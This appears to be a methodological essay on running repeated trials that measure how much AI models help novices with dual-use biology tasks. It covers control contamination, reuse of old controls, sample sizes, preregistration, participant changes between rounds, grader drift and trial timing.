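In the Active Site trial, 4 of 76 controls (5.3%) reported some AI use, so the observed difference would be about 95% of the true one. For cell culture, the observed difference of 13.6 percentage points would correspond to a true difference of 14.4.

This probably overstates the correction. Two of the four said they had used AI once, and the other two in no more than a quarter of sessions, so they are unlikely to have received the full benefit. But Hong and colleagues have no answer from another seven controls. Even if all seven had used AI as much as the AI arm did, c would be 14.5% and the true difference 15.9 points, so contamination can't explain the trial's small results.

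AI use by controls could matter much more in later rounds. If 30% of controls used AI, a true difference of 20 points would appear as 14, and the trial would need about twice as many participants to detect it. An increase in c, the share of controls who use AI, can also create a false trend. If c rose from 5% to 25% while the true difference stayed at 20 points, observed uplift would fall from 19 points to 15.

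Interviewees suggested locked-down laptops, separate schedules for the arms and an "amnesty" after the study, when participants could admit to using AI without penalty and researchers could then exclude their data. But people who break the rules may have been struggling or unusually determined, so excluding them makes the arms less comparable. It is safer to keep everyone in the main analysis, report c and give the corrected difference beside the observed one. Paskov and colleagues also note that rewards for success, which make a trial more realistic, give controls a reason to cheat.

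### Reusing controls from earlier rounds

Recruiting new controls for every round is expensive, so evaluators may want to reuse the old ones. Medical statisticians have studied this practice in platform trials, which the US FDA's draft guidance *Master Protocols for Drug and Biological Product Development* (2026) defines as trials that evaluate several drugs in an ongoing manner, with drugs entering or leaving over time. A repeated uplift trial has much the same structure, with models in place of drugs.

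When a new drug is added to a trial that is already running, the people assigned to the control arm from then on are its concurrent controls, and those assigned earlier are its non-concurrent controls. Likewise, when a new AI model is added in round 2, the round 1 controls are non-concurrent for that model.

If each arm has 75 people, adding 75 old controls to the 75 new ones makes the estimate of uplift about as precise as it would be with 100 new people in each arm, which saves 50 participants. Even a million old controls could at most halve the variance of the estimate, because they don't reduce the chance variation in the AI arm.

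Reusing old controls can bias the uplift estimate if the control success rate changes over time. In the example at the start of this section, that rate rose from 6% to 12%. Pooling the two control groups gives 9%, so model B's uplift appears to be 15 points instead of 12. With no new controls, it would appear to be 18. Recruiting more people doesn't remove this bias. At 75 people per arm, the typical size of the total error is 6.2 points with or without the old controls, because the bias offsets the gain in precision. With larger arms or a steeper trend, pooling increases the total error.

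Bofill Roig, Krotka and colleagues (2024), in *Treatment-control comparisons in platform trials including non-concurrent controls*, compare several ways to correct for the trend. The simplest is a regression with one term for each arm and one for each period:

expected result = control result in period 1 + effect of the arm + effect of the period

This assumes that the period affects every arm equally, that its effect is constant within the period, and that the effects add up on the scale of the model. The first and last assumptions are a problem for uplift, because whether a trend is the same in both arms can depend on whether we measure it in percentage points or as a ratio. In our example, the success rate rose by 6 points in the control arm and by 8 among model A's users, so the trend in points was stronger among the AI users. But the control arm's rate doubled while the AI users' rate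 rose by two thirds, so the trend as a ratio was stronger in the control arm.

The correction also needs data from which to estimate the trend. *Two approaches to analyze platform trials incorporating non-concurrent controls* (Bofill Roig, König and colleagues, 2022) describes two established methods that use data from all treatment arms to do this. If each round of an uplift trial has only a control and a new model, no AI arm appears in more than one round. The regression can then estimate the trend only from the controls, so the old controls add nothing to the estimate of the new model's uplift.

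A carried-over arm supplies the missing information by providing a second estimate of the control arm's success rate in round 2. The new controls give a direct estimate of 12%. Adding model A's 8-point improvement to the old controls' 6% gives an indirect estimate of 14%. If the arms are of equal size and similar variance, the indirect estimate has three times the variance because it depends on three arms instead of one, so the regression gives the direct estimate three times as much weight. The combined estimate is 12.5%, which puts model B's uplift at 11.5 points.

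The main value of a carried-over arm is the direct comparison between models. Recruiting one just to make old controls usable wouldn't be worthwhile, because the variance of the uplift estimate falls by only 12.5%, half of what simple pooling would achieve.

Bayesian methods offer other compromises. The "Time Machine" assumes that results drift fairly smoothly from one time interval to the next. Another method uses the old controls as prior information about the new ones, and relies on them less when control results have varied a lot between periods. Analysts can also choose how much skepticism about the old data to build in. Only two or three rounds provide little evidence about how much results normally vary, so the analyst's assumptions will strongly influence the estimate.

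Some evidence supports adjusted reuse. *On model-based time trend adjustments in platform trials with non-concurrent controls* (2021) tested the regression in simulations with two drugs and concluded that the gain in efficiency can outweigh the risk of bias, especially in small trials. Uplift trials are small, but their rounds may be months apart and AI is changing quickly, so their time trends could be larger than those in most drug trials.

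Early decisions about one arm can also affect the results for another. *On the inclusion of non-concurrent controls in platform trials* (2025) shows that an interim analysis of the first drug can bias the estimate for the second, and proposes an estimator that greatly reduces the bias. A similar bias would arise if a team tested several models in round 1 and carried over whichever had done best. Part of that model's success would be luck, so its users would tend to do worse in round 2. This drop would appear in the regression as a downward trend between rounds, which would inflate the estimate of the new model's uplift.

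Regulators still put randomized comparisons first. The FDA recommends random assignment and says that if the ratio of drug to control participants changes over time, the analysis should account for the different periods. Its European counterpart, the EMA, plans to cover non-concurrent controls in a paper on platform trials. The EMA's *Concept Paper on the Development of a Reflection Paper* (2026), which is about control data from outside a trial, calls randomized trials the gold standard.

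Equal arms are better when the difference between models matters, so one piece of the FDA's advice on drug trials doesn't carry over well. To improve each comparison between a drug and a shared control, the FDA suggests considering a larger control arm, for example in the ratio √2:1:1 for a control and two drugs. With 300 people, this ratio gives 124 controls and 88 people per model. Compared with three arms of 100, it lowers the variance of each model's estimated uplift by about 3% but raises the variance of the estimated difference between the models by 14%.

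Most uplift trials should recruit new controls in every round, use only those controls in the main analysis, and report a supplementary adjusted analysis that includes controls from earlier rounds.

### How many people each comparison needs

The usual formula for the number of people per arm, n, needed to detect a difference between success rates p1 and p2 is

n = [ 1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)) ]² / (p1 − p2)²

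where p is the average of p1 and p2. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided significance level of 5%, and the 0.84 to 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. Dropouts would add to these numbers.

| Comparison | Success rates | People per arm |
|---|---|---|
| Large uplift over a low baseline | 5% and 20% | 75 |
| Moderate difference between two models | 20% and 30% | 293 |
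| Model A and control in round 1 of the example | 6% and 12% | 356 |
| Model B and control in round 2 of the example | 12% and 24% | 160 |
| Models A and B in round 2 of the example | 20% and 24% | 1,680 |

A trial large enough to detect whether AI helps may be far too small to detect whether the latest model helps more than the previous one. The difference between successive models will usually be smaller than the difference between either model and no AI, and detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many participants.

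Comparing the uplift measured in separate rounds doesn't avoid this problem. Suppose controls succeed 10% of the time in both rounds, while success with AI rises from 20% to 30%. Detecting that 10-point change in uplift takes about 431 people per arm, or 862 per round, because chance affects four success rates instead of two. A second round with a control, the old model and the new model would need three arms of 293, or 879 people. That is almost the same number per round, but including the old model gives a comparison that doesn't depend on people and the internet staying the same between rounds. Comparing only the two models would take 586 people.

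A better outcome measure can reduce the sample size needed. Under the assumptions of the ten-segment example in the previous section, measuring the share of segments completed instead of a single pass or fail would reduce the sample from 293 people per arm to about 110, for the same difference in points.

The formula's accuracy depends on the success rates entered into it. Active Site's team chose its sample size to give 90% power with a one-sided test. In its simulations, the team assumed that 58.5% of controls would succeed at molecular cloning and 42% at virus production, but the actual figures were 18% and 12%. Its assumption for cell culture was 53%, close to the actual 55%. Repeating a trial helps because the team can use the first round's results to plan the second.

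A nonsignificant difference doesn't show that two models are equally helpful. A team that wants to rule out an improvement of 10 percentage points has to choose its sample size accordingly. If both models have a true success rate of 20%, the team needs about 250 people per arm for an 80% chance that the 95% confidence interval will exclude an improvement that large.

### What to preregister for a series

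A preregistration is a dated record, made before the results are known, of what researchers will compare and how. Hong and colleagues registered their trial before participants started, and registered the full analysis plan later, before they knew who was in which arm. Between the two registrations, they replaced their planned statistical test, which is unreliable when successes are rare, with one that is reliable in that case. They had also specified in advance when they would take the seeds for assigning participants from a public source of random numbers, so that nobody could repeat the draw until they liked the result.

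A series needs these safeguards in every round, as well as rules that connect the rounds. The most important rule sets the primary comparison. This should be with the internet-only control if the team wants to know whether a model is dangerous, and with the carried-over model if it wants to know whether models are becoming more dangerous. A team can make both comparisons by testing the new model against the control first, then against the old model only if the first result is significant. Each test can then use the full 5% level without raising the overall chance of a false positive above 5%. The Active Site test was one-sided and could detect only a benefit from AI, but a series should use two-sided tests because a newer model could be less helpful than its predecessor.

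The team must also set out in the protocol how it will choose models. Hong and colleagues selected developers whose models did best on three sets of biology questions. A series of studies could use a similar rule with a cutoff date. The carried-over arm could use the previous round's new model whatever its result, so that a lucky result would not influence the choice.

Repeated testing increases the chance of a false alarm. If AI never had any effect and a team ran six independent rounds at the 5% level, it would have a 26% chance of at least one significant result. Dividing 5% by six keeps the overall chance below 5%, but each round then needs about 54% more participants. The team must also know in advance how many rounds there will be.

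It is unclear whether a series should correct for repeated testing, since each round informs a decision about a different model and a stricter threshold makes it easier to miss a dangerous one. A reasonable compromise is to keep the 5% level in each round and require a quick confirmatory study before any costly or irreversible action. Reusing controls makes false alarms harder to recognize, because one unusually weak control group would exaggerate uplift in every round that included it.

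If the team looks at the results during a round, it tests the same model repeatedly, which raises the chance of a false positive. Two equally spaced looks at the 5% level give a false positive rate of about 8%. The protocol should either forbid early looks or set a stricter threshold, such as 2.9% at each of two looks.

The team should state in the protocol which result would trigger action. For example, the developer might strengthen its safeguards if the whole confidence interval for uplift lies above 10 percentage points. A trial with 75 people per arm and success rates of 5% and 20% would not meet this condition, because its interval runs from about 5 to 25 points. The trial is large enough to detect some uplift but not to show that uplift exceeds 10 points. The team should therefore also specify what happens when the interval includes the threshold. For instance, the developer could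 keep temporary safeguards while the team recruits more people.

A trigger based only on the risk ratio would be a mistake. In the example at the start of this section, the ratio stayed at 2 even though the share of AI users who succeeded doubled. A second trigger could apply to the AI arm's success rate, regardless of the control arm's rate.

### What forecasters would infer from a repeat

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to establish in advance what different trial results would mean. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the institute asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict, before seeing the Active Site results, what share of each arm would complete all three core tasks.

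| | Internet-only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. The virologists did worst, but the groups were small and the differences were not statistically significant. Most people expected AI to help much more than it did, which is a good reason to write predictions down before a trial.

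The survey also asked for the probability that a human-caused disease outbreak, accidental or deliberate, would kill at least 100,000 people or cause $1 trillion in damage in 2028. The median answer was 0.3%. Three months later, 65 of the forecasters learned the trial's results and answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%.

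Parry and colleagues then asked them to imagine a repeat in 2026 with newer models, in which 25% of AI users and 5% of controls completed the core tasks. With this fivefold uplift, the median estimate of outbreak risk rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. If half of the participants succeeded, it rose to 1.3%.

These are opinions about a hypothetical result, and they don't show that fivefold uplift would double the risk. In the first survey, the middle half of the estimates ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. The range narrowed in the second survey, but by then forecasters had seen one another's answers as well as the trial's results, so some of the agreement may be conformity. Still, a team choosing a trigger can start from these answers, which are already on record before anyone has a new result to defend.

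The forecasters didn't expect such a result soon. Their median prediction was that 7% of AI users would complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 repeat. A repeat the size of the original would have about a 94% chance of detecting the fivefold uplift. Detecting the predicted rise from 7% to 11% would take about 800 AI users in each of the two trials.

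## Keeping participants and graders comparable over time

Anyone who attended every session of the Active Site trial had 156 hours of laboratory practice and would be too experienced to join a repeat. A team planning a second round can invite back people who have already learned the tasks, or recruit new people who may differ from the first group.

### Returning participants or new recruits

A fixed pool is a group of people who take part in every round. Researchers can compare each person with their own earlier result, so stable differences between people cancel out. Suppose that scores have variance σ² in both rounds and that one person's two scores have a correlation of r. The variance of the change in the average score is then

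- 2σ²(1 − r)/n for n returning people
- 2σ²/n for separate groups of n people in each round

If r is 0.6, 40 returning people measure the change as precisely as 100 new people per round.

Suppose a team tests one model in round 1 and a better one in round 2, and enrolls both returning participants and new recruits the second time. Any change in the returning participants' performance includes whatever they learned between rounds. Learning also tends to reduce measured uplift, because someone who already knows how to do a task needs less help.

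| | Internet-only control | AI arm | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 20% | 35% | 15 points |
| Round 2, returning participants | 45% | 58% | 13 points |
| Round 2, new recruits | 20% | 42% | 22 points |

Uplift rose by 7 points among the new recruits, who hadn't done the tasks before. With only a fixed pool of participants, the team would have concluded that it fell slightly.

A mixed panel like this one also measures how much the returning participants have changed. Returning controls did 25 points better than new ones, but practice may not explain the whole difference, because people who come back are rarely typical. Suppose half of a pool learns quickly and succeeds 40% of the time, while the other half succeeds 10% of the time. If 90% of the quick learners return and only 50% of the others do, the pool's average rises from 25% to 29% even if nobody has learned anything. Researchers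 can check for this by comparing the round 1 scores of people who returned with the scores of those who didn't.

Dropout also shrinks the pool. If four fifths of the members return each time, about a third of the original group is left after five returns.

A crossover design removes some of the practice effect. Each person does one task with AI and another without it, in random order. Suppose AI adds 20 points, practice adds 10 points to whichever task comes second, and people who start with AI score another 8 points on the task without it because of what they learned. People who start with AI then score only 2 points higher with it (20 − 10 − 8), while people who start without it score 30 points higher with it (20 + 10). Averaging the two cancels the practice effect but gives 16 points, which is 4 too low because of the carryover from AI.

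In a crossover study, where each participant works with both the old and the new model, skills learned with the first model carry over to the second. Drug researchers can reduce carryover by waiting until the first drug has left the body, but uplift researchers can't make participants forget how to grow cells. If they test each model when it comes out, they also can't randomize the order, because the newer model always comes second. They can randomize it only by bringing back the old model and testing both in the same round.

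New tasks stop returning participants from reusing remembered answers, but participants keep the general skills they have learned. A trial of what novices can do therefore needs new novices every time, perhaps with a small returning group to measure the effect of practice.

Studies that need experts may have to use a fixed pool of participants, because experts are scarce and expensive. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that a study of legal work had recruited law students because practicing lawyers cost too much. In a narrow specialty, the volunteers may run out. If 200 people know the field well enough and a quarter of them agree to take part, a single round of 50 uses all of them. A fixed pool does less harm with experts than with beginners, because someone with ten years of laboratory experience learns less from another month of it. Experts still remember particular questions,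 though, so they need new tasks each round.

### People who won't work without AI

METR encountered severe selective participation when it repeated a trial with experienced software developers. In the original trial, which used data from February to June 2025, AI tools made tasks take 19% longer (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The second trial began that August with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones (METR, 2026). It covered more than 800 tasks, which the developers submitted from their own projects. METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI, and they recorded how long it took.

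The returning developers took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). The 19% slowdown in the original trial was an average over everyone who took part, so comparing it with the 18% speedup does not show how much the returning developers changed. METR considers the new data only very weak evidence about the size of the change.

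The main reason is that more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Among those who did join, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without. Some were less likely to finish a task if they weren't allowed to use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put more people off.

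These refusals leave some of the largest gains out of the data. Suppose 70 of 100 developers save 10% of their time with AI and the other 30 save 50%. The average saving is 22%, but it falls to 15% if 20 of the 30 refuse to take part. METR therefore thinks its estimates probably understate how much AI speeds up developers, and expects the problem to worsen as models improve.

Most biology trials avoid part of this problem. Researchers set the tasks, so participants can't hold back the ones on which AI would help most. Researchers also usually assign each person to one arm for the whole trial. METR is considering adopting both practices, but warns that assigning people rather than tasks could lead more people to refuse to take part, and gives less precise results. Novices also don't have to give up an established way of using AI in laboratory work. But students who use AI for all their coursework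 may refuse to go eight weeks without it, and there will be more of these students each year.

METR's other ideas include shorter, more intensive trials with higher pay. A biology team could also promise control participants free AI access and training after the trial. At a minimum, it should record how many applicants withdraw once they learn they might not get AI, and how many leave after being assigned to the control arm. If those numbers rise from round to round, the team knows its participants are changing.

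Questionnaires avoid the problem because nobody has to stop using AI. From February to April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about how much more value they produced with AI. But respondents have to guess what they would have achieved without it, and METR's earlier trial found that such guesses can be quite unreliable.

### A small panel that did many tasks

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a study by Scale AI and SecureBio that combined a small panel tested repeatedly with a larger group who took part only briefly. Ten people without a science or engineering background answered written questions over two months, switching between working with AI and without it from one task to the next. Another 47 people, who had a technical background and could program, mostly did one longer task each, either with AI or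 without it.

| Task set | Group | Time limit per task | Tasks | People per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Form Virology | Technical | 13 hours | 1 | 15 |
| Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark | Technical | 5 hours | 3 | 15 |
| World Class Biology | Non-technical | 6 hours | 20 | 2 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Non-technical | 1.5 hours | 60 | 2 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Non-technical | 1.5 hours | 40 | 2 |
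| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Non-technical | 1.5 hours | 40 | 2 |
| LAB-Bench | Non-technical | 1.5 hours | 28 | 2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Non-technical | 4 hours | 18 | 1 |

People working with AI could use several models, including o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Opus 4 became available halfway through, but only 11% of participants used it. Controls could use the ordinary internet, with AI summaries turned off in search. Everyone earned an hourly rate with no bonus for correct answers, so controls had little reason to cheat.

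AI users outscored controls on seven of the eight task sets. On the Virology Capabilities Test, their average score was 27.7%, compared with 5.1% for controls and 22.2% for experts who had no AI. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, the scores were 41.3%, 10.4% and 31.0%. On Long-Form Virology, the exception, controls scored 58.2% and AI users 53.4%. The researchers had given both groups the published paper the task depended on, which probably removed much of the advantage of having AI.

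On many tasks, a model working alone outscored novices using models. For example, the best model scored 49.2% on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, compared with 25.3% for novices using models. This suggests more skilled users could have scored higher with the same models.

Overall, Zhang and colleagues report the 4.16-fold difference in accuracy mentioned earlier, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. But they also describe the interval as one for an odds ratio, which compares p/(1 − p) between the arms, where p is accuracy. Their adjusted accuracies, about 5% and just over 17%, fit an odds ratio of about 4, but accuracy itself rose only about 3.5-fold.

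The ten participants gave about 390 answers on the written tasks, or 39 each, which is enough to show that AI greatly helped these ten people on a wide range of questions. Alternating between AI and control tasks also kept differences in ability from distorting the comparison. Participants may have carried some knowledge from AI tasks into later control tasks, but that would make the measured benefit too small, so it can't explain the large effect.

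But the panel is much weaker evidence about novices in general. If the benefit of AI varies between people with a standard deviation of 15 points, the margin of error on the average benefit for ten people is about 11 points either way, however many questions each person answers. Some participants also had experience testing AI models or writing prompts, so they may have used AI better than most. The alternation between tasks with and without AI followed a fixed pattern rather than a random one, so participants could tell in advance whether they would have AI for the next task.

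After two months of biology questions, the same ten people would be even less suitable as novices in a second round. They could still help compare two models if both models and the questions were new to them. Each of the longer tasks has 15 people, so only seven or eight are in each condition, which is too few to measure a modest improvement between model generations.

### When new recruits are better at using AI

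Recruiting new participants solves the problem of practice, but the public they come from is also getting better at using AI. Data from Claude users give a rough idea of the effect. Anthropic (2026) sampled a million conversations from one week in February 2026 and compared people who had signed up at least six months earlier with newer users. The earlier users' conversations were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed. The gap was about 3 points among people doing the same kinds of tasks, and 4 after further adjustment for things like the choice of model and the country. Practice may not explain the gap, because early users may always have been more skilled, people who got poor results may have left, and Claude itself judged which conversations had succeeded. But a gap of that size would matter in a repeated trial, where the difference between two models may also be only a few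 points.

Before assigning people to arms, researchers can measure each person's skill at using AI models with a 20-minute test that involves solving a few harmless problems with a model's help. The test should use the same frozen model in every round. If it used the latest one, a better model would raise everyone's score, and analysts would mistake the improvement for better users.

Suppose that 40% of recruits score high on the test in round 1 and 70% do in round 2.

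| | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Success with AI, low scorers | 20% | 26% |
| Success with AI, high scorers | 40% | 46% |
| Success with AI, everyone | 28% | 40% |
| Success with AI, if 40% were high scorers | 28% | 34% |

The success rate with AI rose 12 points, from 28% to 40%. In round 2, 26% of low scorers and 46% of high scorers succeeded with AI. If the round 2 recruits had included the same 40% share of high scorers as in round 1, the success rate would have been 0.6 × 26% + 0.4 × 46% = 34%, a rise of 6 points. The other 6 points came from having more skilled users. If controls succeeded 15% of the time in both rounds, whatever their test score, uplift rose from 13 points to 25, but would have risen only to 19 with the round 1 mix of skills.

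Some of the remaining 6 points may still not come from the model, because a short test misses some skills. Researchers can check this by including a study arm that uses a model from an earlier round.

Recruitment quotas achieve the same thing in advance. The team could fill 60 of every 100 places with low scorers in each round, which guarantees enough of them for a precise comparison. But those places get harder to fill over time. If only one applicant in ten scores low by 2030, the team will need about 600 applicants to find 60 low scorers. People who have avoided AI for that long may also be unusual in other ways.

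Standard training narrows the differences between recruits, so a change in the public's skill matters less, but it also makes recruits better at using AI than most people. Giving the skills test both before and after training shows how much difference remains. Reweighting is better for finding out whether the model has improved, but the 40% is better for finding out what people can do with AI today, because the new users' skill is part of the risk.

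### Blinding graders and measuring their agreement

Graders can also become stricter or more lenient over time when marking work of the same quality, which is called grader drift. This may happen because new graders replace old ones, or because the same graders come to expect more after seeing better answers.

Graders should be blind to the arm an answer came from, as they were in the Active Site trial, and to the round. A grader who knows that someone used the latest model may expect a good answer and score it too generously. To hide the round, a team can remove dates and model names and mix old answers with new ones in the same batch.

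Hiding the arm from graders is harder with written work. In the Scale AI and SecureBio study, answers averaged about 92 words with AI and 41 without, and AI users wrote more step-by-step lists. A fixed answer form with a word limit would remove some of these clues. Researchers can also ask graders to guess the arm for each answer. If graders are right much more than half the time in a trial with two equal arms, the blinding has failed.

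At least two people should independently grade some of the answers. The simplest measure of their agreement is the percentage of answers to which they give the same grade, but this can look high by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

κ = (po − pe)/(1 − pe)

Here po is the observed agreement, and pe is the agreement expected if each grader kept their own totals of passes and fails but assigned them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

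Suppose two graders mark 100 plans. Both pass 5, both fail 85, and each passes another 5 that the other fails, so they agree on 90%. But each passes only 10% of the plans, so chance alone would give 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82% agreement, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.44. If each had passed half of the plans, 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80, so the same agreement rate is less impressive on a task at which few people succeed.

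The acceptable level of agreement between graders also depends on the task. The US National Center for Education Statistics expects nearly 100% exact agreement on a simple two-point mathematics question but accepts 60% on a complex six-point writing task.

### Regrading old answers

Two graders who have both become stricter can agree perfectly, so agreement within a round doesn't reveal drift. To detect drift, graders have to mark old answers again. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a long-running test of American school students, routinely has current graders re-mark answers from an earlier assessment. *Score Range and Percentage of Exact Agreement for the Constructed-Response Items*, from the National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), covers reading answers from 2012 that graders marked again in 2020. NAEP also checks agreement within the same year by sending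 5% of answers in large state samples, and 25% in smaller national ones, to a second grader.

Suppose a panel of experts in round 1 of an uplift trial passed 30 of 100 controls and 50 of 100 AI users. In round 2, new graders pass 26% of controls and 47% of AI users. Uplift seems to have barely changed, from 20 percentage points to 21.

The new graders also mark all 200 old answers, without knowing which ones are old.

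| Original grade | New grade: pass | New grade: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Fail | 6 | 114 | 120 |
| Total | 66 | 134 | 200 |

The new graders are stricter. They changed 20 passes to fails and only 6 fails to passes. If the standard hadn't changed, the two kinds of change should be about equally common, and a split this uneven would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

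They pass 75% of the answers that the old panel passed and 5% of those that it failed. If the old panel would have passed a share R of the new answers, the new graders should pass

Q = 0.75R + 0.05(1 − R)

which gives R = (Q − 0.05)/0.70. For the controls, this is (0.26 − 0.05)/0.70 = 30%. For the AI users, it is (0.47 − 0.05)/0.70 = 60%. On the old standard, uplift rose from 20 points to 30, which the stricter grading had hidden.

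Dividing by 0.70 also makes the margin of error more than 40% wider. The calculation treats the old panel's grades as correct, so it would exaggerate the difference between the arms if those grades contained many random errors.

A team that can regrade every old answer doesn't need the formula. In this example, the new graders pass 26 of the old controls and 40 of the old AI users, so by their standard uplift was 14 points in round 1, compared with 21 in round 2. The increase is just as clear, and both figures come from the same graders. The team should still check each arm separately, because graders might have become stricter only about the long, list-filled answers that AI users tend to write.

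If the team regrades only a sample, the agreement rate depends on which answers are chosen. In this example, the graders' agreement is 75% on old passes and 95% on old fails. A sample with equal numbers of each would give 85%, but a set where only a tenth of the answers had passed would give 93%. *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* (2022) shows that exact agreement and a common test for drift can both mislead for this reason, and that reweighting the sample corrects their expected values.

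Drift among human graders may be small when a large testing program trains and monitors them. The testing company Measurement Inc. summarizes a study in which mathematics grading stayed fairly stable over time, while graders became slightly stricter on short English answers and changed in both directions on essays. In total, these changes affected a student's final scaled score by less than one point. Uplift trials usually have only a few graders, though, so one unusually strict grader can have a much larger effect.

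### Instruments and AI graders

For laboratory work, an instrument can often replace a grader's judgment. Instruments drift too, but technicians can check them in every round against a reference sample with a known value. Instruments are little help in judging a written plan or explaining why an experiment failed. Those tasks need experts with a detailed marking guide, who cost more and disagree more.

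AI graders are cheap enough to mark everything, but their developers often replace them. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 models graded 2,377 school essays. All five version changes in the study altered how strict the grading was. On a scale of 0 to 1,000, the average grade fell by 133 points from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 and rose by 125 from Amazon's Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite. One model also became unavailable during the study.

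Updating a model grader can change the spread and ranking of its scores as well as its average strictness. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared old and new versions of three open-weight models as graders of research proposals. The new version of Mistral Small was more lenient on average, but 93% of its scores were the same value, and 59% of the proposals selected for the top 30% changed. A team that used such a grader to pick the best plans would get a very different list after an update.

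The remedy is again to regrade old work. *Who Drifted* (2026) explains that the old answers and their human grades stay the same, so if an AI grader's scores for them change, the grader must have changed. In Sunkavalli's data, regrading 20 essays was usually enough to detect four of the five version changes, and the smallest took about 100. Adjusting each version to match human grades on 100 essays almost entirely removed the false 133-point decline.

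That adjustment corrects the average but not the mistakes on individual answers. With a pass mark of 600, one of the strictest models wrongly failed 56% of all essays before adjustment. Afterwards it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%, so about a quarter of the results were still wrong. Asking the model to grade each essay several times made its grades more consistent but not more accurate.

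Keeping one open-weight grader forever doesn't fully solve the problem either, because an unchanged AI grader can stop agreeing with people when the answers it receives change (*PromptOps*, 2026). A grader that worked well on the short plans of 2025 might misjudge the long, polished ones that people write with a newer model. Regrading the 2025 plans wouldn't reveal this, so in every round experts also need to grade a random sample of new answers from each arm.

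## How often to repeat a trial, and what it costs

Four new frontier models came out during the eight weeks of the Active Site trial. Luca Righetti, who helped to lead it, accepts in his February 2026 METR essay that running a trial for every release is infeasible. He proposes rounds that each cover several models, perhaps two a year at first and more over time. These would also show how much we can learn about real users from the quicker tests run between rounds.

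That last part will take years. If each round includes two new models, six rounds over three years will give 12 models with both a test score and an uplift measurement. In a trial the size of Active Site's, each uplift figure has a margin of error of up to about 15 percentage points either way, so only a strong relationship between test scores and uplift would be visible.

### Six-monthly rounds and the 2026 calendar

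Between June 9 and September 22, 2026, Anthropic alone released four models in two product lines, Fable and Opus. Here is how they would have fitted into an eight-week trial that began on June 9 and was repeated 26 weeks later, on December 8.

| Model | Released | Overlap with a trial from June 9 to August 3 | Wait for the December round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | June 9 | All eight weeks | None |
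| Opus 5 | July 24 | Last 11 days | 20 weeks |
| Fable 5.1 | September 1 | None | 14 weeks |
| Opus 5.5 | September 22 | None | 11 weeks |

The trial would have fully covered one of the four, and only if the team had recruited everyone beforehand and got access to Fable 5 on the day it was released. By December, a team with room for two new models would probably choose Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, or whatever had replaced them. Opus 5 would then never have its own trial, and would have to be judged from quick tests and the results for neighboring models.

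Publishing the results adds to the delay caused by waiting for a round to start. Active Site's last session was on August 22, 2025, and Hong and colleagues dated their paper February 18, 2026. The public waited almost 26 weeks for the results, more than three times the length of the trial, though funders and developers may have seen them sooner.

If models come out at random times and each joins the next round, the time from release to result is as follows.

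| Rounds per year | Average, with 4 weeks of analysis | Longest, with 4 weeks of analysis | Average, with 26 weeks of analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 weeks | 64 weeks | 60 weeks |
| 2 | 25 weeks | 38 weeks | 47 weeks |
| 4 | 18.5 weeks | 25 weeks | 40.5 weeks |

Going from two rounds a year to four saves 6.5 weeks on average and nearly doubles the cost. Cutting the analysis from 26 weeks to four saves 22 weeks for every model. A standing protocol makes this feasible, because the analysis code already exists after round 1. The team could report the primary outcome within a month and publish the detailed paper later.

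Active Site has said that it is committed to repeating and refining its method. Its job advertisement for a *Summer Humanities Fellow* offered people with less than two weeks of laboratory experience places in another eight-week project, from June 26 to August 21, 2026. Active Site describes the project as a study of how people from various backgrounds teach themselves basic techniques, so it may or may not be a repeat of the 2025 trial. Opus 5 was released halfway through the project's scheduled dates.

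### How a continuous trial could work

Righetti gives the continuous trial only one sentence, so the details are open. One version would work like this:

1. Around the 10th of each month, 60 new people start, and each stays for eight weeks.
2. The team randomly divides them in equal numbers among the internet-only control and the models then current.
3. A newly released model becomes an extra arm from the next intake.
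4. Once a model has a successor in its own line, its arm takes no new people.
5. The team compares each model with controls from the same intakes.

With the four Anthropic models, the first five intakes would have looked like this.

| Intake | Control | Fable 5 | Opus 5 | Fable 5.1 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | 30 | 30 | – | – | – |
| July | 30 | 30 | – | – | – |
| August | 20 | 20 | 20 | – | – |
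| September | 20 | – | 20 | 20 | – |
| October | 20 | – | – | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 120 | 80 | 40 | 40 | 20 |

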